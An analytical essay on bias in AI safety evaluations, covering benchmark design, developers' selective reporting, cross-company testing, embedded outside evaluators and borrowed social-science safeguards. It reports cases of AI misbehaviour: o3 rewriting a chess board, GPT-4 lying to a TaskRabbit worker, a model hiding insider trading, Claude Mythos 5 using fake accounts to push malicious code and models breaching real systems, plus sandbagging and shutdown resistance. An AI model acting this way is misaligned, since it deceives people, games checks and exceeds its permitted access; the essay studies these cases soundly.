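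These correlations describe a particular set of models as much as they describe the benchmarks. If developers had put more safety training into their more capable models, safety scores would rise with capability even if capability did nothing for safety. A correlation between ranks also doesn't show how much a score changes with capability. Ren and colleagues also wrote about the "slope" between capability and safety. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), nostalgebraist objected that they hadn't explained the term and that slope and correlation are related. The difference between slope and correlation matters in practice, because a benchmark could rank models exactly by capability while the best and worst were only two points apart. A good safety technique might then improve the score far more than a bigger model would.

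Later work supports part of the 2024 finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested 53 models and found that rankings on ethics and some other benchmarks resembled capability rankings more than they resembled each other. But over-refusal scores on OR-Bench didn't resemble capability scores. The paper's main results held for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

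Sometimes the result depends on how evaluators calculate the score. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied tests for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless, correlated at only 0.16, even though it was calculated from the same answers. R-Judge's official measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" would have an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models studied.

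The same study shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, it was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The safest model on AgentHarm was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable in the study. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so this model may have looked safe partly because it was bad at the tasks.

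A safety score's correlation with capability matters to some users but not to others. A funder may not want to pay for research on a problem that will shrink anyway as models improve. Ren and colleagues take a similar view, defining safety research as work on goals that are separable from general capability. A hospital needs a model that gives correct advice about drug doses, and has no reason to value that advice less because it comes from a more capable model. Ren and colleagues recommend that builders report each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, which would let the funder and the hospital each decide how to use the score.

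## Evaluators' interests and expectations

AI developers test their own models and publish many of the results in system cards, the documents they release with a new model. They have an interest in good scores, but, as with industry funding in bisphenol A research, this is only a reason to look for bias. An auditor therefore has to find out how an interest or expectation could have changed a result. Either could affect which tests evaluators choose, which results they report, how they interpret ambiguous behaviour, and what the developer lets them publish.

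### What developers leave out

Developers have a lot of freedom in choosing tests, and according to *EvalSafetyGap*, they use different attack methods, judges and numbers of attempts. If each attempt to jailbreak a model has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% in 10 attempts and 87% in 100. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures. The survey therefore accepts a system card as evidence of the procedure a developer says it followed, but not as independent evidence that its model is safer than a rival's.

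*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, to find out which results developers publish. It scored how well each one reported on seven topics, including bias, hate speech and other sensitive content, privacy, and environmental costs. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

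Part of that gap comes from how the team gathered the reports. They found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a study that didn't cover privacy couldn't lower the outsiders' average for privacy, but a developer's report that didn't cover privacy scored 0 on it. A developer who covered three topics in full detail and left out the other four would average 9/7, or about 1.3. An outside study that covered one topic equally well would get 3. The gap is weak evidence that outsiders report more carefully, though the developers' low average shows that they leave a lot out. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, not whether the test was sound.

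Interviews with ten people at model developers suggest that some omissions are deliberate. One said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said that companies don't want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything". But others blamed a shortage of staff and good tests. Commercial interest also can't explain everything, because the reports nonprofit developers released with their models averaged 0.56, the same as companies' reports.

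Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators are selective too. They mostly study popular models from the United States and China, so a little-known model may get no outside scrutiny. Outside evaluators also need the developer's help to measure some things, such as the energy used in training or the data labellers' pay.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published their findings at the same time. The companies used simulated settings and turned some safeguards off, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary on learn-anthropic.pages.dev. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that they looked for behaviours including flattering users, helping with misuse,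 resisting shutdown and whistleblowing.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI simply found its own models best. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat, however, lists o4-mini among the models that resisted jailbreaks. Both results can be true, since a model may resist jailbreaks but comply with a plain harmful request.

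The clearest difference in refusals came from OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy. Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Which behavior is better depends on what the evaluator values. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions and gets 20 right and 10 wrong, while another declines 10 and gets 50 right and 40 wrong. A company that considers a wrong answer worse than none will count the first model's caution as a strength, but a company that wants its model to be useful may count it as over-refusal.

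Each company's idea of good behaviour also influenced what it tested. OpenAI checked whether models followed its "instruction hierarchy", an order of priority for conflicting instructions from developers and users. Claude models did very well on this, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* Anthropic's interest in whistleblowing also involves a value choice, because if a model finds evidence of fraud and emails the authorities without asking anyone, some people will call it dangerously independent and others will be glad. Later research supported by Anthropic tested models from four companies on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced them to choose between competing principles, and the models often responded very differently.

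A developer's tests can favour its own models even when a rival's model wins. Suppose Anthropic's Claude scores 80 and OpenAI's o3 scores 85 on Anthropic's tests, while Claude scores 70 and o3 scores 90 on OpenAI's. o3 leads by 5 points on Anthropic's tests and by 20 on OpenAI's. The gap might be smaller on Anthropic's tests because Anthropic trained Claude on similar material, or just because the two sets of tests measure different things. Running both sets of tests on both models reveals the difference but not its cause, and it can't reveal an assumption that both companies share.

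### Reading intentions into behaviour

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Funders withdrew after Terrace published these results.

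In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see similar dangers in research on AI *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They point out that a small, close-knit group writes most papers on scheming, and that many of its members expect very powerful AI soon and worry about it. People with such expectations may interpret ambiguous behaviour as scheming.

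Some of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. In one famous case, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and falsely told them it was blind. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Other studies have weak controls. In one, researchers compared a model told to answer certain questions wrongly with a model told to answer correctly. They presented the difference as a warning about "sandbagging", or hiding one's abilities, but it shows only that models follow instructions.

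How an experiment is framed can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. If researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut down, it may ignore the instruction to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control in which the model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers as often between desserts, the researchers have found confusion about conflicting instructions rather than a wish to survive. Summerfield and colleagues also object to definitions that turn mistakes into misconduct. One study of chess counted an unexpected move as a possible "hack", a definition so loose that it could make a weak player look like a cheat. The charge still seems fair for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.

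Researchers who study scheming had already accepted some of these limits. In one experiment, a model hid its insider trading from its manager. The researchers called the result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often such deception happens. That is a good defence of a modest claim, because a single well-documented case can show that a model is able to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues reply that others later cite such cases as stronger evidence than they are.

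Contrived scenarios can also be useful. Engineers test a bridge with more weight than it will normally carry, and evaluators can find out where a model fails by putting it under unusual pressure, though this doesn't tell them how often that pressure will occur in real use. Some of the dispute over mental language also matters less for safety than for psychology. If an AI agent disables the monitoring software of the company using it, the company has a serious problem whether or not the agent "intended" anything.

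Apollo Research, one of the groups that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, has since moved towards testing explicit hypotheses. In a new project at OpenAI, it will assess four claims, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One is that models haven't attempted "subversion" during internal use. A single clear attempt would refute this claim, which makes testing it a definite improvement on identifying scheming by impression.

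Newer evidence is also less anecdotal. In August 2026, AISI reported on a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Evaluators can count these runs without a theory of machine intentions, but the count doesn't explain why the model acted as it did or show how often it would do so elsewhere.

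### Expecting good behaviour

Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to rule out simple explanations before they call a behaviour scheming. This puts the burden of proof on those who suspect danger. That is sensible for a psychologist who wants to avoid false discoveries, but a safety regulator might put the burden on the developer, because missing a dangerous model could be much worse than wrongly suspecting a harmless one.

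Evaluators who expect good behaviour may also stop testing too early. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, there is a 65% chance that 43 runs will show no misbehaviour. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, evaluators need about 300 runs without misbehaviour, and even then the model may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

Anthropic's handling of several hacking incidents shows how a reassuring interpretation can change. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic wrote to the US Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of this mistake rather than evidence of misaligned goals. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company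 later retreated from that letter. The mistake is a plausible explanation, since a model that believes it is in an exercise has some reason to attack the systems it finds there. But this explanation also suited Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and the company noticed that set only while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the gap to an automated search, which the company chose because of the number of transcripts and its wish to disclose quickly. There is no sign that anyone hid the fourth incident, but the company found it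 because it was preparing for outsiders to look.

Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. Finding those four is some evidence that the search works, but they all came from tests that the same partner had built, so it may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

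Even when evaluators agree on what a model did, they may disagree about why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. The difference matters a great deal to a buyer, because better training should carry over to ordinary use, while good behaviour prompted by a test may not.

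### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally. In autumn 2026, two companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them, on quite different terms.

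| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
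| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 and gave the evaluator's team company hardware and office space, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

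Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, details the conditions of its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI pays for computing but not for staff. It approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce can't publish results about internal models, so the public wouldn't learn of a problem found only in those models, although the committee would. This is the most worrying restriction, because outsiders have no other way to study those models' risks.

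Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This may prevent errors, but it also gives OpenAI some control over embarrassing testimony. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe these limits essential to the project.

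Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outsiders the same access as employees. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". One argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. The company also included Claude's review of the assessment, so one of the reviewers was its own model.

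In October, METR published its own review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

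That last doubt is the most serious, because a method that could only report a low risk would fail Anderson's test. Even a method that sometimes reports a high risk may provide little reassurance. Suppose someone thinks a high risk and a low risk equally likely, and that Anthropic's method would report "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. A report of "low" should raise their confidence that the risk is low from 50% to only 54%. (These figures are invented.)

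This review predates the embedded arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and they made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. The veto can still matter even though Anthropic didn't use it here, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows. If a company commissioned ten reviews, of which six were favourable and four critical, and blocked three of the critical ones, readers would see six favourable reviews and one critical one. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and METR's published criticism suggests that it hasn't.

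Outside review can also improve a developer's argument. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected to survey evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also noted that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which Anthropic's overall argument missed. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one so readers could compare them.

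Two more documents followed in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

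Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This may be true, and it would serve safety as well as business, since faster rivals could make AI more dangerous. But a company that wanted to hide weak evidence could give the same explanation. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another evaluator might have judged differently.

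### Ties between evaluators and companies

An outside evaluator can publish a result that a developer would rather leave out, and has less reason to explain away bad behaviour. But it may still depend on the developer for access and share its assumptions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR works in a research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the standards for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

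These ties are a good reason to check METR's work, but they don't show that its conclusions are wrong. METR criticised Anthropic's methods and disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold, although we can't know whether evaluators without such ties would have been harsher. METR's other commitments may influence it in the opposite direction. It depends on supporters and reports to them on its study of AI risk (METR, 2026), and people who join or fund that work may expect to find danger. These influences may not cancel out, because social ties might affect how METR words a criticism, while its mission might affect which risks it studies.

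Goodfire has a different relationship with OpenAI. The company studies the internal workings of AI models, and its findings will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

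Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice if an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly. This remedy doesn't require evaluators to be free of ties. Readers would still have to trust them not to lie, but not to make every difficult judgement correctly. Anthropic's redactions in November removed most of what METR's readers would need for such a check.

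## Procedures for detecting bias, and whether they transfer to benchmarks

Social scientists and medical researchers have been looking for bias in their own work much longer than AI evaluators have. Some of their procedures work on benchmarks almost unchanged, but others depend on things that benchmarks lack, such as trials that take years to run or raters who can't tell whose work they are rating.

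### Campbell's list of threats

In 1957 the psychologist Donald Campbell listed ways a study of a social programme can mislead. Suppose pupils' marks rise after a school adopts a new reading scheme. The scheme may have worked, but the pupils are also a year older ("maturation"), and the town may have opened a library ("history"). Researchers identify which problems on the list are plausible in their case and look for evidence against each.

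Cook and Shadish (1994), in *Social Experiments*, report that critics disputed Campbell's broad types of validity but not the specific threats to validity, which researchers use regularly. The list of threats grew as people learned from failed studies. For example, Campbell and Thomas Cook later added "treatment diffusion", in which people in one group copy what another group is getting. Several threats have close counterparts in benchmarking.

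| Threat | In a study of people | On a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| History | Something else happens between two measurements | A company changes a filter between two test runs |
| Instrumentation | Raters grow stricter over time | A company updates the model that serves as judge |
| Testing | People improve because they have taken the test before | A model has already met the prompts in training |
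| Treatment diffusion | The comparison group copies the treatment | One developer trains its model on a rival's safer replies |
| Regression to the mean | People with extreme scores drift back towards the average | Prompts that a model failed once draw fewer failures the next time |

Regression to the mean is easy to overlook. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of responding harmfully to each of 1,000 prompts. It fails about 100 of them, and the builders keep those 100 as a "hard" benchmark. The developer then makes a trivial change and runs the benchmark, and the model fails about 10. The model is as likely to respond harmfully as before, but its measured harmful-response rate has fallen from 100% to 10%. Running the old version again on the same 100 prompts would reveal this.

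Most of Campbell's threats to validity concern causes, so they are most useful when a developer claims that new training made a model safer. They help less in deciding whether "harmful" is the right name for what a judge counts. Researchers need to rule out only the plausible threats, but Cook and Shadish admit that plausibility is "slippery", so evaluators who share an outlook may all dismiss the same threat.

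### Methods that err in different directions

Guba and Lincoln's "critical multiplism" comes from Cook, who called it "postpositivist critical multiplism". It assumes that every method has some bias. When a choice has no clearly right answer, researchers list the options, work out which way each is likely to push the result, and use several that push in different directions. If these give similar results, none of those biases alone can easily explain them. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, especially value replications by a theory's critics.

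Psychotherapy research is one example. In 1977 Smith and Glass pooled many studies and concluded that psychotherapy works. Critics replied that the answer might have changed if Smith and Glass had separated randomised from non-randomised experiments or sorted the therapies more finely. Other researchers tested these objections and then raised new ones. The arguments slowed as the major objections ran out, and reviewers now agree that therapy is effective.

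Adding methods to a benchmark helps only if their biases differ. Suppose a model's true harmful-response rate is 20%. Three judges that share a bias might report 25%, 26% and 27%, and readers could mistake their agreement for accuracy. If the judges had different biases, they might report 13%, 21% and 26%. The average here happens to be right, but even if it weren't, readers could see from the spread that they shouldn't rely too much on any one judge.

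Campbell and Donald Fiske had already made a similar idea measurable in 1959, with the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several attributes, each by several methods. Scores for the same attribute should agree across methods, and should agree more closely than scores for different attributes measured by the same method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* adapted this test to benchmarks for gender and racial bias. If the gender questions in BBQ and in DecodingTrust, another benchmark, both measure gender bias, models should rank similarly on them. But the gender and race rankings within each benchmark agreed more closely than the rankings for either attribute did across benchmarks, so a benchmark's design seems to affect the rankings more than whether its questions concern gender or race.

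A complete matrix needs every attribute measured by every method, and nobody has built safety benchmarks that way. Existing benchmarks are also not fully independent of one another. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 42.6% reuse data from earlier ones, so two benchmarks that agree may share some of their prompts.

Researchers can get more independence by using a different kind of evidence. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluating studies of mechanisms (how a cause produces its effect) alongside the usual evidence can reduce some biases in both kinds of evidence. For a refusal benchmark, that might mean examining a model's internal workings to see whether it declines the filing cabinet question because it recognises a possible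 theft or because it reacts to the word "locked".

### Signalling questions

Medical reviewers use a structured tool to assess the risk of bias in each trial they include. The best known is RoB 2, from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covers five possible sources of bias, such as how patients were allocated to treatments and how the outcome was measured. For each source, assessors answer factual "signalling questions", such as whether the people who measured the outcome knew which treatment each patient had received. An algorithm turns their answers into a proposed verdict of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

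The questions are mostly about what researchers did rather than what they wanted, so an auditor can answer most of them without guessing at motives. But trained people still disagree about the answers. Minozzi and colleagues (2020), in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, had several raters apply RoB 2 to the same trials. Their agreement on the overall verdict was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly because an overall verdict depends on many smaller ones. If two assessors agree 85% of the time on each of five areas, independently of the other areas, they will agree on all five only 44% of the time. An auditor should therefore publish the separate answers as well as the verdict.

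Signalling questions for a safety benchmark might include these:

- When the builders set the judge's threshold, did they know how each model would score under it?
- Did the raters who checked the judge come from the population that the builders name?
- Did the builders report every model and every run?

"No information" would probably be a common answer, and it would be a finding in itself.

The procedures transfer least well when auditors need to estimate how much a flaw affects a benchmark's scores. Medical researchers have compared thousands of trials to measure how much particular flaws change results, and they still haven't settled the question. Savović and colleagues (2012) found that trials without double-blinding exaggerated treatment effects by 13% on average, but Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) found no average difference. Zhang's twelve judge prompts and the hand-labelled replies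 in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are a start on the same work for benchmarks. Until much more of it is done, auditors who rate a benchmark "high risk" will be able to identify where bias could have entered but not how much it changed a score.

### Settling the choices before seeing the results

Researchers who preregister a study deposit their hypotheses, measures and analysis plan before they collect data, so readers can tell which choices came before the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments and preventive measures funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcome in advance, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Other things changed over those years too, but such a large fall suggests that researchers had previously had too much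 freedom to choose which outcome to emphasise.

Benchmark builders could deposit their prompts, judge instructions, category weights and threshold before testing any model. They could publish only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the deposited file that would change if anyone edited it, to keep developers from training on the prompts.

Cheating on preregistration would be much easier than in medicine. A medical trial takes years and hundreds of people know it is under way, but an evaluator can run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the ranking, adjust the threshold and then "preregister" the new one. Evaluators could make cheating nearly as hard as in medicine by registering the threshold before a particular model exists and then testing that model.

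Blind analysis is a safeguard that takes less work. Some physicists have a computer add a secret number to their data and remove it only once they have settled the analysis, so that they don't stop looking for mistakes when the answer looks right. An evaluator could replace the models' names with codes until the team has fixed the threshold, the exclusions and the weights. Somebody outside the team should hold the key, because well-meaning people sometimes interfere. Cook and Shadish repeat a story about staff at early childhood centres who secretly came in at night to alter a computer that was assigning places at random. The staff wanted it to make the choices they considered professionally correct.

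Blinding the raters is harder, because people who read many AI replies can come to recognise a model's style. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that language models can do so too, and that they tend to score their own writing higher. Evaluators could remove telltale phrases, but a warning may both identify the model and help make the reply harmless. In a double-blind trial, the patients also don't know which treatment they are getting. The equivalent for a benchmark would be a model that can't tell it is being tested, and evaluators increasingly doubt that they can arrange this.

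### Rivals who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study jointly and write down beforehand which results would count against each side. The Cogitate Consortium published one in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of two theories of consciousness had agreed on conflicting predictions, and teams that favoured neither theory tested them on 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither side abandoned its theory, but readers learned which predictions had failed without trusting either side's account.

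The dispute over AI scheming would suit this approach. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that some apparent resistance to shutdown is only confusion about conflicting instructions. They and the researchers they criticise could agree on the control experiment, which would measure how often a model wavers between desserts. They could also agree on how much more often than that the model must resist shutdown before both sides would call it self-preservation.

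This works only where both sides accept that they disagree about a fact. A cautious benchmark builder and a permissive one could jointly measure how often a model explains how to drill a lock. They might agree on the figure and still disagree about whether the explanation is harmful.

### Swapping the sides

The psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a thought experiment for researchers who suspect that their politics has shaped a measure. In the *turnabout test*, they reverse the political or group content of a study and ask whether they would still accept it. The test follows from Tetlock's view that value neutrality is impossible but still "a useful benchmark". Curry (2014), in *Is the road to scientific hell paved with good moral intentions?*, quotes the 1994 article in which Tetlock called for the same standards of evidence for popular and unpopular hypotheses. (Curry is a climate scientist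 who thinks that other climate scientists fail to do this.)

*Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (Duarte, Crawford and colleagues, 2015), which Tetlock co-wrote, contains a good candidate for the test. Some psychologists measured "denial of environmental realities" by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that there are ample resources on Earth for anyone who works out how to use them. People who agreed were counted as in denial. Duarte and colleagues object that this is a vague opinion rather than the denial of a fact. A researcher with opposing views could as easily describe people who disagree as being in denial about human creativity. Duarte and colleagues suggest that a better measure would be to show people a time-lapse film of the sea rising over an island and ask whether the sea is rising.

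People fail comparable tests in experiments. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) describes partisan bias as judging "otherwise identical information" more favourably when it supports one's own side. Ditto's team had earlier combined 51 experiments and found the bias about equally strong in American liberals and conservatives, though critics dispute this similarity.

Builders can apply the test to a safety benchmark one prompt at a time. *InfoOps Bench* penalizes a model for promoting Russian, Chinese or Iranian claims. Its builders could swap in a similar claim from an American campaign aimed at foreign voters and ask whether they would still call a reply that promotes it harmful. If they wouldn't, and can't give a good reason, such as the American claim being true, they have found a value choice they hadn't noticed.

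AI companies have published similar-looking tests that examine the model instead of the measure. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* described 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might request an essay supporting a Democratic policy and the other an essay supporting a Republican one, and a judge checks whether the two replies are equally helpful. For even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a test of about 500 prompts that asked about the same topics with different political slants. OpenAI reported that strongly worded liberal prompts pulled its models away from objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

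In both tests, the main judge was one of the company's own models. Anthropic repeated its grading with other judges, including GPT-5, and published the test so that others could run it, which makes favouritism easier to catch. A harder problem is deciding which prompts are mirror images. Requests for an essay supporting higher taxes and an essay supporting lower taxes make a fair pair. But if a test paired an essay saying that vaccines cause autism with one saying that they don't, a model that helped equally with both would look perfectly even-handed, even though the first claim is false.

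Researchers can at least pretest their pairs. PsyPost's *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?* describes how rival scientists wrote mirrored political statements, such as one linking higher intelligence scores to liberal views on social issues and another linking them to conservative views on spending. The scientists had people of different ideologies rate the statements and kept only the pairs that showed no overall bias. Pretesting would also improve an AI company's test, although the result would still depend on who rated the statements. A turnabout test can show where a builder treats two sides differently, but the builder has to argue for or against the difference on other grounds.

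### Models with a known fault

Benchmarks can have positive controls, like the animal studies of bisphenol A. For a positive control, an evaluator trains a model to have a particular fault and checks whether the benchmark detects it. A negative control is a model known to lack the fault, which the benchmark shouldn't flag.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that objective. They then asked four teams of human auditors to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only send the model messages, and had no access to its internal workings or training data. Most benchmark builders who test commercial models have the same limited access.

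*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, also included negative controls. One team trained some models to hide their abilities and left others honest, and another team tried but failed to tell them apart reliably. A little extra training on correct answers brought out the sandbagging models' full abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Some honest models would therefore have been wrongly flagged as sandbagging, and nobody would have noticed this problem if the study had tested only sandbagging models.

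Evaluators no longer have to train every control themselves. *AuditBench* (2026) offers 56 models with implanted faults of 14 kinds, including flattery and secret political loyalties, which the models don't disclose when asked. For a simpler control that needs no training, an evaluator can submit made-up output from three imaginary models and compare the scores with what they should be.

| Control | Harmful-response rate should be | Over-refusal rate should be |
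|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| Gives full and expert help with everything | 100% | 0% |
| Answers everything with a paragraph about the weather | 0% | 0% |

A judge that only searches for refusal phrases would give the weather model a harmful-response rate of 100%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found a similar flaw in a well-known test of AI agents. The test counted empty responses as successes, so an agent that did nothing could outscore some real agents.

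A benchmark that detects an implanted fault may still miss a natural one, because developers may make the implanted fault cruder or more consistent. The bisphenol A researchers had a similar problem when they couldn't agree whether their control drug had any effect at the dose they used. Missing a strong implanted fault is therefore more informative than detecting one. Whether a model is a positive or negative control also depends on what someone considers a fault. A model trained to discuss the Tiananmen massacre frankly would be a positive control under China's standard and a negative control under an American one.

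### Saying where the researchers stand

In a positionality statement, researchers describe the parts of their background that may have affected their work, such as nationality, profession or politics. The practice comes from qualitative research, in which a single interviewer may influence every response. Duarte and colleagues, for example, disclose that they include a liberal, a centrist, two libertarians, one person whose politics fit no label, and a "neo-positivist contrarian" who thinks researchers shouldn't disclose their politics because readers should judge scholarship on its merits.

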